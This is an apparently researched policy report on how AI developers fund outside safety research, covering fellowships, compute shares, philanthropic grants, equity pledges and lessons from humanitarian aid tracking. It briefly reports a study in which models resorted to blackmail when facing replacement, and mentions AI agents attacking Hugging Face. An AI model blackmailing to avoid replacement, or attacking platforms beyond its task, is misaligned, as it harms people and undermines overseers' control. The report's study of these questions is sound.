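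For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a desk in Berkeley or London. Over four months, that is roughly $67,000 in pay and $60,000 for computing, or $127,000 per fellow. At those rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25m, well over twice the AI Safety Fund's original commitment. This estimate is rough because earlier cohorts had different lengths and may have had different pay. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* also reports that the programme no longer focuses only on AI safety. Even so, fellowships may well be Anthropic's largest support for safety research by non-employees.

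The computing allowance shows how much a connection with Anthropic matters. Each month, a fellow gets about 15 times what a successful applicant to the company's researcher access programme normally gets as a one-off.

The newer OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, API credits and mentors from OpenAI. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI (2026) did not include the stipend amount or the number of places in its announcement, so readers cannot use it to estimate the programme's cost.

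| Programme | Support | Length | Who picks the subject? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | 12 months | Researcher, within broad areas | OpenAI's publication policy applies |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in credits | Not stated | Researcher, on Anthropic's priority topics | No rule on the programme's page |
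| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Credits last 12 months | Researcher | Often needs the company's written approval |
| Anthropic Fellows Program (2026) | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing | 4 months | Mentors propose, fellows choose | Public result is the aim |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend and credits, no sums announced | Almost 5 months | OpenAI lists priority areas | Paper, benchmark or dataset expected |

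Some fellowships don't fund safety research. Anthropic also advertises fellowships in science and conceptual reasoning that pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. These fellows have fixed-term contracts and build tests and training environments for Claude. They are temporary staff who improve a product, so their pay should not be counted as safety funding or as funding for outside researchers.

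OpenAI was open about a similar purpose for its 2022 residency, which it described as a pathway to a permanent job. It paid residents as full employees for six months, so they were inside researchers from the first day, whatever they studied.

### Are fellows outside researchers?

Anthropic's safety fellows meet the employment half of the test for an outside researcher. Anthropic said in its first call for applicants that fellows would not officially be employees, and in a 2025 job listing it called the scheme an "external collaboration program". The fellows mostly use tools available to any outsider, such as open models and public APIs.

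The fellowships do less well at letting researchers choose what to study. In its first call for applications, Anthropic said that its mentors would lead the projects. Fellows now have more say, since they choose among ideas that mentors pitch and help shape the work. But a fellow who wanted to study something that no mentor had proposed, or that Anthropic thought unimportant, would probably have to go elsewhere. A university team with an Alignment Project grant has much more freedom because it proposed the research itself.

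The results don't suggest that Anthropic suppresses bad news. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models in a simulated company and gave them access to emails. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. Other projects have been more directly useful to the company. One fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples of them became, in Anthropic's words, "a key component" of its safeguards. This is valuable safety work, but a company might reasonably have paid its own staff to do it.

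More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. Taking a job there doesn't turn a fellow's earlier research into inside research, but the hope of getting one is more of a problem. Anthropic judges the fellows' work, so fellows who want a job there have a reason to choose projects it will like. This could influence those who never get an offer as well as those who do.

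The case for the schemes is that they train people for the whole field. Anthropic set out to widen the pool of safety researchers and doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate or machine learning experience. If 35% of fellows joined the company, nearly two-thirds did not, and Anthropic says it has helped "many more" to work on safety at other organisations, though it gives no number. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. In early 2026 the company reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The difference isn't necessarily a decline, because newer fellows have had less time and producing a paper isn't quite the same as publishing it.

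Recruitment alone doesn't seem to explain the cost. At $127,000 per fellow and a hiring rate of 35%, Anthropic would be spending around $360,000 for each person it hired. It might still think that good value if the alternative was hiring the wrong people, but the money also produces research that Anthropic and anyone else who reads the papers can use. There is no comparison with what the fellows would have done without the programme. Some would have entered the field anyway, perhaps through MATS, a training programme that no developer runs. MATS says it has supported over 630 researchers, and its former participants founded groups such as Apollo Research, which has since won an AI Safety Fund grant. Its new residency lasts six to 24 months, long enough for work that wouldn't fit into a four-month fellowship.

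Fellowships are probably best counted in a separate category between inside and outside research. Anthropic's fellows would count as outside researchers under a test based on employment alone, but most would not under a strict test of who directs the research. OpenAI's fellowship is labeled "independent", but whether its fellows count as outside researchers depends on whether they can overrule their mentors about what to study and publish.

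The classification matters because it can change a company's outside share even when its spending stays the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI publicised its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI had presumably planned the fellowship earlier, so the timing proves little. But a company that cut its safety staff and kept its fellowships would report a higher outside share while spending less on safety overall.

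### Access without a grant

For some research, the developer's permission is more useful than money. A researcher who wants to find problems in a model before its public release needs the developer's cooperation, which outside grants cannot replace.

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to models including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to change or cancel the service and to review researchers' prompts and the model's answers. Monitoring helps prevent misuse of an untested model, but it also lets the company watch an outside team's experiment before the team has published anything.

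Anthropic keeps unreleased models out of its credit programme and reserves them for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". In at least one case it went further and gave an outside researcher the same model access as its employees, while the researcher stayed at another organisation and agreed to keep company secrets. Such an arrangement lets the researcher use what an employee uses without depending on the company for a salary, but the duty of confidentiality can make findings harder to publish.

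Under an October 2026 arrangement with METR and SecureBio, two non-profits that test models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic brought outside evaluators into the company. They still count as outside researchers if they design their own tests and report their own conclusions, but they would be closer to contractors if Anthropic set the tests. The outside share counts only money, so it excludes this access, which may be worth more to the evaluators than a large grant.

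METR is funded by donations, and its policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and credits. SecureBio has received grants from the AI Safety Fund. A pooled grant is less of a conflict than a fee from the company under test, because no single developer can easily withdraw it. METR's policy is stricter, but METR still depends on developers for access. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result might lose access to the next model, so a public promise of continued access would protect its independence better than refusing a fee does.

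## What share of safety spending goes outside, and who pays outside researchers

A $1m grant is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but it can fund a small research group for a year. Describing developers' funding therefore requires two measures, the share of a developer's safety spending that goes to outside researchers (the outside share) and the share of those researchers' income that comes from developers. The two can differ widely. For example, if a developer spent $500m a year on safety and gave $5m of it to outside researchers whose total income was $10m, its outside share would be 1%, but it would provide half of their income.

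### The missing safety budget

Some grants are public, but calculating the share that goes outside also requires the developer's total safety spending. OpenAI's non-profit granted $6.26m for safety research in 2024. That would be about 12.5% of the total if OpenAI as a whole spent $50m on safety that year, and about 1.25% if it spent $500m. Both totals are invented, and the list of grants is not enough to tell which is closer.

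Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The prospectus could have included a total, because a company has to disclose its finances before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers.

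Other developers' accounts are unlikely to show how much they spend on safety. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development costs, but not to divide them by subject, so Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can comply without publishing a safety budget.

However, Anthropic has published enough about its computing for a very rough estimate. It spent $8.95bn on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38bn to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After allowing for free use of Claude, the article estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93bn on training, research and its own use of its models. Anthropic treats all its computing as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

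Anthropic also disclosed in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Applying that 6% to the $5.93bn gives about $356m for the half-year. To reach an outside share of even 5%, Anthropic would have had to give outside researchers about $19m in those six months. That is nearly four times the $5m or so that the AI Safety Fund, with all its backers, had reported paying to its second-round grantees by December 2025.

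The $356m estimate could be too high or too low. The $5.93bn includes some internal use that isn't research, which pushes the estimate up. Salaries are a large cost for any research team, and leaving them out pushes it down. One week in July also may not represent the half-year before it. The estimate is useful mainly for showing that total safety spending appears to be hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than tens of millions.

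Press accounts also disagree about a 12% figure from the same disclosure. Soni and The Indian Express report that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dates the sample to 13–20 July, reports that AI-driven work made up 12% of all the research computing. On that reading, the 12% does not measure safety work. This section uses only the 6% figure, because the accounts agree on it.

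#### What counts as safety work inside a company

When computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it described its 6% as conservative. This is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating its safety effort, but it also makes the outside share larger, because the same outside grants are divided by a smaller safety total. If including the mixed work had doubled that total, the same grants would have made up about half as large a share.

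Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economics paper on how a developer should divide its computing power, notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and that genuine safety work can advance capability. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Two companies could therefore report different outside shares only because they classify the same kind of experiment differently.

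Independent checks may help. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside evaluators it brings in will monitor figures such as these, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could check how the computing is classified as well as the arithmetic. But even a verified share of computing would not be a safety budget or show how much money went outside the company.

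### Promises about safety spending

OpenAI's best-known promise of this kind was its 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over four years, as Gan recounts. Press reports later claimed that OpenAI had not kept it. To check, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, how much alignment work had used since then, and what the company counted as alignment work.

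The pledge's wording makes it even harder to check. "Secured to date" ties the pledge to a fixed amount of computing, so the promised share of OpenAI's current computing shrinks as the company grows. If its computing had grown tenfold since 2023 (an invented figure), the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. The four years also run into 2027, so a team that received little in the first year could in principle get the rest later, although research delayed by three years is much less useful when models change every few months. OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing the original amount and how much alignment work has used each year.

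In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's reported 6% is much lower, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the proposal concerns whole budgets, including staff, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research as defined here. A third of Anthropic's $5.93bn would be nearly $2bn in six months, more than five times the rough estimate above.

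Neither the 20% target nor the one-third target specifies how much should go to outside researchers. A developer could meet both with its own staff and never fund a university, or miss both and still give most of a tiny safety budget to outside researchers. An internal target might even lead a company to give less, since moving computing from outside grants to its own safety team could help it reach the target. A rule meant to support outside research would need a separate minimum for it, preferably in cash.

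Public scorecards don't show what share of safety spending goes to outside researchers either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers partly on their support for outside research. A poor grade can embarrass a company that does nothing. But a grade that combines grants, model access and mentoring doesn't show how much money left the company, and graders can't calculate the share if the company doesn't disclose its safety budget.

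### Who pays outside researchers

Funding is easier to trace from the researchers' side, because the largest funders are philanthropies that tend to announce their grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and creating organisations for the field). It was on track to commit over $1bn in 2026, and committed $352m in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals exclude its biosecurity grants.

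OpenAI's non-profit gave $6.26m in 2024, according to its tax return, while Coefficient Giving gave $168m. If they had been the only funders, the non-profit would have provided 3.6% of the total. Other developers gave money too, but developers would have needed to give $56m between them, about nine times the non-profit's amount, to provide a quarter of their combined total with Coefficient Giving.

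This comparison is imprecise, partly because Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments, some of which cover several years, while the non-profit had paid out nearly all of its grants by the end of the year. Some of Coefficient Giving's money also went to training or security work rather than research. If only half of the $168m funded research, the non-profit's share rises to 7%. Including other philanthropies and governments would lower it again. The evidence suggests that developers directly provided a small minority of outside researchers' money in 2024, but it is too limited to calculate an exact percentage.

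OpenAI's share for 2026 is less certain. The $7.5m it committed to the Alignment Project is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year. Adding all of the OpenAI Foundation's $130m for AI resilience, much of which isn't for safety research, would raise OpenAI's share of the two funders' combined total to about 12%. The share could be much higher if the unconfirmed report of $1bn in Foundation approvals is right and a large part was for safety.

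#### The largest grants side by side

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160m for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is the base and the other $52m depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base is about three times the £27m fund that UK AISI announced for the Alignment Project.

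Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, was one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving writes that its staff recommended more than $70m for Redwood over two years. The $36m might be one year's part of that, since twice that amount is $72m, but this is a guess. Adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

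| Giver and recipient | Sum | Stage | Conditions or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160m | Award | $108m base, $52m conditional |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | $36m | Award | May be part of the next row |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | Over $70m | Recommended by staff | Two years |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI | $68m | Recommended by staff | Three years |
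| OpenAI to the Alignment Project | $7.5m | Commitment | Shared among many teams |
| AI Safety Fund to 11 groups | Over $5m in total | Disbursement | Money from developers and philanthropists |
| OpenAI's non-profit to Carnegie Mellon and to Berkeley | $950,000 each | Reported as paid in 2024 | Superalignment research |

Epoch AI publishes data and tests that track AI progress, so not all of its $68m would pay for safety research as defined here. The money is also described as "recommended", which is a step before being awarded. That difference may be small in practice, because Coefficient Giving now typically needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator.

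Philanthropic money has also moved faster than most developer money. Resolution needed six weeks to get from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant, while applicants to the AI Safety Fund's second round waited most of a year. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after they first spoke. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. A decision made in 12 days by a few people gets less outside scrutiny than the Alignment Project's two rounds of review, but a researcher without a salary may prefer the faster process.

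#### Why one percentage can mislead

The dollar share of funding that comes from developers can hide how much individual groups depend on them. Suppose one institute receives $90m from philanthropy, and nine small university groups receive $1m each, half of it from developers. Developers then provide $4.5m of $99m, or about 5% of the field's income. Yet nine of the ten groups get half their money from developers, and the average across all ten is 45%. The real grants follow a similar pattern, with a few very large awards to independent institutes and many smaller ones to university teams.

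Ideally, a survey would ask each group for its income by source and report both averages. University groups would complicate the answers, because the university often pays the professor's salary while a grant pays for students and computing. A developer might then supply a small part of a group's total income but all of the money for its safety experiments.

Outside researchers who don't rely on developers for money may depend on one philanthropic source instead. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later. Coefficient Giving's own largest funder is Good Ventures, according to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Coefficient Giving supports. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. If the couple stopped funding this work, a field that took no money from developers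 could still lose much of its income.

Some philanthropic money will also end up with AI companies. Resolution plans to buy time on computer chips and "tokens", the units in which companies charge for the use of their models. If it buys the tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic, part of its grant from Coefficient Giving becomes revenue for a developer. A full account of developers' support for the field would subtract these purchases from the developers' own grants. The net figure could be negative for a group that receives little grant money from developers but runs many experiments on commercial models.

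### Founders' and employees' shares

Direct grants may soon matter less than the personal wealth of people who work for developers. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the company's last private share price. After the company listed on 19 November 2026, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the pledge at $112bn, using the offer price of $83 a share.

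WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17. At that price the same pledge was worth about $131bn, $19bn more than the day before, but no charity had received any of that increase. Estimates of the founders' stake also differ. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values it at roughly $150bn at the offer price, which would make the pledge $120bn.

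The pledge is a weak commitment, since Anthropic's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua. The founders sold over 23 million shares in the offering, for about $1.9bn at the offer price, but the sale was not itself a donation. At least one co-founder planned to make a donation within weeks of the listing, KSL reports. Until the founders name recipients, none of the $112bn should be counted as awards, let alone as funding for safety research.

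#### Why the money waits for stock-market listings

A charity that receives shares in a private company may be unable to turn them into salaries, because the company usually restricts who can buy them. A listing gives the shares a public price and many potential buyers. Large gifts may still take time, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. OpenAI employees may wait longer for a public market, since The Paypers expects that company to list in 2027 at the earliest.

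Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. KSL cites a similar estimate of at least $37bn a year from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Both figures cover giving to all causes, including global health and animal welfare. If 2.5% of Berger's $40bn went to AI safety, that would be $1bn a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit to its AI safety work in 2026.

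Historians of philanthropy have reason to doubt that the money will be given out so quickly. Benjamin Soskis of the Urban Institute told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of danger around AI should make these donors act more urgently. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, warned that spending philanthropic money well is hard and doesn't follow automatically from having it. Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff supports his point, because somebody has to find the researchers and read their proposals.

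#### Is it developer funding?

Founders give their own money, but the company pays the match on employees' gifts. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches employees' giving at up to 3-to-1. If an employee gave $1m to a safety institute and Anthropic added $3m, three-quarters of the $4m would be developer funding. Crediting the full $4m to the employee would leave out the company's contribution, and crediting it all to Anthropic would overstate that contribution by a third.

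It is harder to decide whether to count founders' and employees' gifts when measuring how much researchers depend on developers. Someone who gives away shares in a company may still own others, and may not welcome research that lowers their value. According to thezvi, Anthropic also gives employees special shares with votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they pledge to charity. An employee can therefore gain influence over the company before any charity receives money.

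Some of these gifts create no conflict, however. A former employee who sells all her shares and puts the cash in an independent foundation has no more reason to protect the company than any other rich donor. If her gift counted as developer funding just because she earned the money at a developer, Good Ventures' grants might have to count too, since Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, now Meta, which trains its own frontier models. The measure would then count most of the field's income as developer money and be nearly useless.

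The most practical solution is to publish a range. The lower figure would include only grants and matching donations from companies and the foundations they control. The upper figure would add gifts from people who still work for a developer or hold a large stake in it. Readers could then see how much of the apparent dependence comes from company decisions and how much from personal wealth.

Even unconditional gifts create a financial risk. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming tied to the value of the companies under scrutiny, and that value can change quickly. Prospective buyers put Anthropic's expected valuation at up to $2tn in early October 2026, according to The Paypers, and some were considering $1.1tn after technology shares fell in November. A serious AI accident could lower the share price and therefore reduce the money for safety research when that research was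 most urgent. Recipients can reduce this risk by selling donated shares immediately and keeping a reserve, and donors can help by giving several years' funding at once.

### What researchers disclose in their papers

Researchers often thank their funders at the end of a paper, so their funding can be checked without relying on companies' announcements. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used a database of these statements to study 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that the share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

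The researchers took the names of funders from Scopus, a large database of scientific papers. They manually reviewed every funder that appeared at least ten times and classified it as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. After merging different spellings of the same company, they had 216 standard names. A program then searched the rarer funders for names that resembled these. In total, they identified 3,136 industry entries among more than 78,000 funder names.

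Gnewuch and Ruas deliberately don't count a paper as industry-funded just because one of its authors works at Google, so their results are lower than those of studies that count authors' employers. They cite earlier research which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. That figure can't be compared directly with their 9%, because a tie may be much looser than a grant for the paper itself, but it suggests that counting grants alone would miss many connections that might affect researchers' judgement.

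The results are also a lower bound, since Scopus relies mainly on what authors acknowledge. Some companies may have published more of their work outside conferences after 2020, so the fall since then doesn't necessarily mean that companies withdrew from research.

The study has more basic limits when applied to safety research. It divides AI into five fields, such as computer vision and language processing, none of which is safety. It would count a paper on detecting lies in language models with thousands of papers on translation and chatbots. Scopus also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, so the researchers replaced it with another. The data end in 2022, before OpenAI launched the Superalignment Fast Grants or developers announced the AI Safety Fund. The 9% therefore doesn't measure what share of safety researchers' money has come from developers since then.

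Pooled funds would make the study's funding categories misleading, even with updated data. A researcher with an Alignment Project grant would probably thank the UK government's AI Security Institute in the paper. The study's rules would then count the paper as publicly funded, although OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund. Grants from the AI Safety Fund might similarly appear as non-profit money. A new study would need a list of safety papers and a way to divide each pooled grant among its funders.

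Even then, a tally of funding statements would count papers rather than dollars, so a paper that acknowledges $1,000 in OpenAI credits would count the same as one that received a $950,000 grant. Funding statements are therefore better at showing how widely developers' money is spread than how much of the work it pays for. They would be especially useful for finding the small university groups that a dollar total doesn't show.

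## How aid agencies and governments track money passed on to others

Humanitarian aid, like developers' money for safety research, often passes through an intermediary before it reaches the people who do the work. A government might pay a United Nations (UN) agency, which then pays a local charity to run a clinic. Since 2016 aid agencies have been trying to measure how much money reaches local organisations. The US government similarly tries to track how much of their federal grants states, universities and charities pass on to other organisations. Both systems cover far more money than the AI safety funds and get more outside scrutiny, but their records still have large gaps.

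### The Grand Bargain's 25% target

In 2016 large donors, UN agencies and international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) signed the Grand Bargain, an agreement to make humanitarian aid work better. They aimed to provide at least 25% of humanitarian funding to local and national actors "as directly as possible" by 2020, according to the *Definitions Paper* (2018) from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates the main humanitarian organisations. The target applies to all humanitarian funding combined, so a signatory that passes on only 2% of its money hasn't clearly broken an individual commitment.

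The phrase "as directly as possible" caused a dispute within about a year. Devex's *Dispute over Grand Bargain localization commitments boils over* reports that NEAR, a network of local organisations, wanted to count only money that went straight from the donor to a local organisation. The signatories settled on a looser rule that allows one intermediary.

In 2023, a group of Grand Bargain signatories, including the US and EU aid agencies, agreed on detailed rules for which organisations count as local. The *Caucus on funding for localisation* requires a local organisation to have its headquarters in the aid-receiving country where it works and not to be affiliated to an international NGO. National and local governments in that country also count. An international charity can't qualify by registering a national branch, but a local group may join an international network if it raises its own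 money and governs itself. A Kenyan charity that also works in Somalia would count as local only in Kenya.

Direct funding goes straight from the original donor to the local organisation. The 25% target also counts money that passes through one pooled fund or one international organisation, but not money that passes through two intermediaries. It excludes aid that an international organisation hands out itself, whether as cash or goods. It also excludes the salaries of the international organisation's staff who support local partners, so that an agency can't count its own payroll as money for local groups.

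### Where the payments should appear

The rules ask donors and intermediaries to publish their payments through at least one of two systems. OCHA, the UN's office for coordinating humanitarian aid, runs one of them, the Financial Tracking Service (FTS). Donors and recipients report the payer, recipient, country and sector to FTS. Its staff then compare the reports, remove duplicates and look up each recipient in a central list of over 12,000 organisations. The list classifies each one as international, national or local, so a donor can't make its funding look more local by mislabelling recipients.

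The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) is a shared format for publishing aid data. Each organisation publishes its own files, and nobody reconciles them with other organisations' files. IATI's recipient categories don't match the Grand Bargain's, so analysts must check by hand whether an NGO belongs to an international group.

Both systems let an intermediary link each payment to the grant that financed it, so a donor could in principle follow its money to a local organisation, but this hardly ever happens. Apart from pooled funds, few intermediaries report their onward payments to FTS. The Grand Bargain framework calls such reporting the biggest opportunity for better monitoring.

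Some organisations have good reason to hide a recipient's name, because publishing it could endanger aid workers. FTS withheld the name for 884 of 19,826 payments in 2022 (about 4.5%), but still showed the donor, the type of recipient and the country. An AI developer that wanted to protect a grantee's privacy could do the same.

### How the result changes with the definition

The yearly *Global Humanitarian Assistance* reports are the usual source for the direct share. Development Initiatives, a research organisation, used to produce them, and ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations, now does. *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026) recalculated the series using data that four UN agencies and the Red Cross published on payments to their partners.

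| Share of humanitarian funding that reached local and national actors | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Direct and indirect, without the UN agencies' partner data | 3.2% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Direct and indirect, with the UN agencies' partner data | – | – | – | 6.7% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

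Other accounts give slightly different figures for the direct share. ODI Global's *Localising education responses in crises* puts it at 3.6% in 2024, and Green's (2023) *Why the 'Grand Bargain' failed to deliver its promise of local funding* puts it at 3.4% in 2020. Pearson and Rieger attribute the small differences between their figures and those in the latest yearly report to the new Red Cross data, corrections in FTS and changes in how they classified some organisations.

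In 2024, local and national actors received $1.4bn directly and $3.6bn in total. The total, which includes money passed through intermediaries, is about two and a half times the direct amount but still well under half of the signatories' target. The argument over whether to count that money matters a great deal to local organisations. No country with a UN humanitarian response plan reached 25% from 2022 to 2024.

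The total also appeared to jump from $1.0bn in 2021 to $3.2bn in 2022. About $1.5bn of the increase came from payments that the four UN agencies had not previously made public. The agencies had presumably been paying local partners in 2021 as well, so better reporting explains much of the apparent progress. AI safety funding could show a similar jump in the first year that developers published all their grants.

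#### Whose money moved the average

Donors outside the Grand Bargain provide much of the direct funding. Saudi Arabia gave local and national actors $1.9bn from 2022 to 2024, including over $1bn for the Yemeni government. The governments that signed the Grand Bargain together gave only about $0.5bn directly, according to Pearson and Rieger. Development Initiatives' *Funding to local and national actors* likewise traced an increase in local funding to donors that hadn't signed. The global percentage of aid that goes directly to local actors can therefore rise even if the signatories give no more, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular donor met its commitment.

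Some of this funding came as goods rather than cash. In 2022 Saudi Arabia gave Ukraine's government fuel for power stations, reportedly worth $300m. That gift was over a quarter of the year's direct funding, by a rough calculation from the published shares and totals.

The amount of money can also fall while the percentage stays steady. According to preliminary data, the direct share was 4.4% in 2025, close to that of the two previous years. But total humanitarian funding had fallen by 27%, so the amount that local and national actors received directly fell by about a quarter. Likewise, the amount of money a developer gives to outside researchers matters more to them than the share of its safety funding they receive.

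### What the tracking missed

Even with the new data, Pearson and Rieger could trace only 61% of humanitarian funding in 2024, up from about a fifth before. For local and national actors to have received 25% of all humanitarian funding, they would have had to receive about two-fifths of the untraced money. This seems unlikely, because even UNICEF, which passed on the highest share of the four UN agencies, passed on only 17% of its humanitarian funding from 2022 to 2024.

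International NGOs account for one of the largest gaps. A group of them told the Grand Bargain they gave local and national actors $717m in 2024, but only $14m of this appears in FTS and $24m in IATI. The NGOs may well have paid the full $717m, but outsiders can't check who got it. Counting all of it would raise the 2024 total from 9.5% to roughly 11%.

The $717m comes from reports that signatories submit each year through an online platform. The Grand Bargain Secretariat's *Highlights of the 2024 Grand Bargain Self-Reporting Cycle* describes this process. UN agencies report their own totals in the same way, and Pearson and Rieger compared those totals with the payments they could find in public data.

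| Organisation | Self-reported for 2024 | Found in public data |
|---|---|---|
| World Food Programme | $1,815m | $261m |
| UN Refugee Agency | $783m | $674m |
| UNICEF | $659m | $582m |
| OCHA's country pooled funds | $329m | $334m |
| International Organization for Migration | $98m | $67m |

The World Food Programme's own figure is almost seven times the $261m found in public data, probably partly because it includes the value of food and cash that local partners hand out on its behalf. The 2023 rules, which the agency did not endorse, exclude this value. The public data also leave out most of the agency's payments through governments, so $261m is probably too low. If the agency's own figure were right, it would add about four percentage points to the 2024 total. The pooled funds' two figures differ by only about 1%, mainly because OCHA publishes each grant.

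Overhead is hard to find because FTS's minimum fields cover the payer, recipient, place and sector, but not how much an intermediary keeps for its own administration. Subtracting what a UN agency passed on from what it received doesn't give its overhead, because the agency also spends money on delivering aid itself. There has been more progress on paying local groups' overhead. The number of organisations with a policy or guidance on this rose from eight to 40 in a few years, but many still pay too little or apply their policies unevenly.

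Totals also don't show whether a grant's terms change as the money is passed on. In a survey of funding for refugee-led organisations, the median grant lasted 24 months when it came directly from a government or foundation, 12 months through most intermediaries and seven months through an international NGO. The sample was incomplete and nearly all the direct donors in it were foundations, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Still, a researcher who gets a one-year grant from a pooled fund has reason to ask how long the fund's backers committed their money for.

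### Why so little has changed

Donors use intermediaries mainly for administrative reasons. A government aid ministry may not have the staff to manage hundreds of small grants or find suitable partners in each country, and intermediaries can take over this work. Some donors also have rules on how much risk they may take or where a recipient must be registered. Some local NGOs rely on intermediaries for technical help and for sharing the risk if something goes wrong. But an intermediary with a one-year grant can't safely promise a local partner three years of funding.

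These reasons are real, but they don't explain why similar agencies pass on such different shares of their money. From 2022 to 2024, UNICEF passed on 17% of its humanitarian funding, the Refugee Agency 13%, the migration agency 3% and the World Food Programme 1.5%. We should expect some difference, because buying and shipping food is expensive and the World Food Programme's figure leaves out payments to governments. The share also varies by country, from 20% in Yemen to 2.2% in Cameroon. Pearson and Rieger couldn't explain all these differences from the data, but at least some organisations seem able to pass on more than they do.

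The Grand Bargain signatories' *Towards Co-ownership* (2022) also criticises intermediaries for sometimes treating local organisations as subcontractors or even employees. A payment to such an organisation counts towards the 25%, although the intermediary still makes most of the decisions. AI developers' fellowships raise a similar problem.

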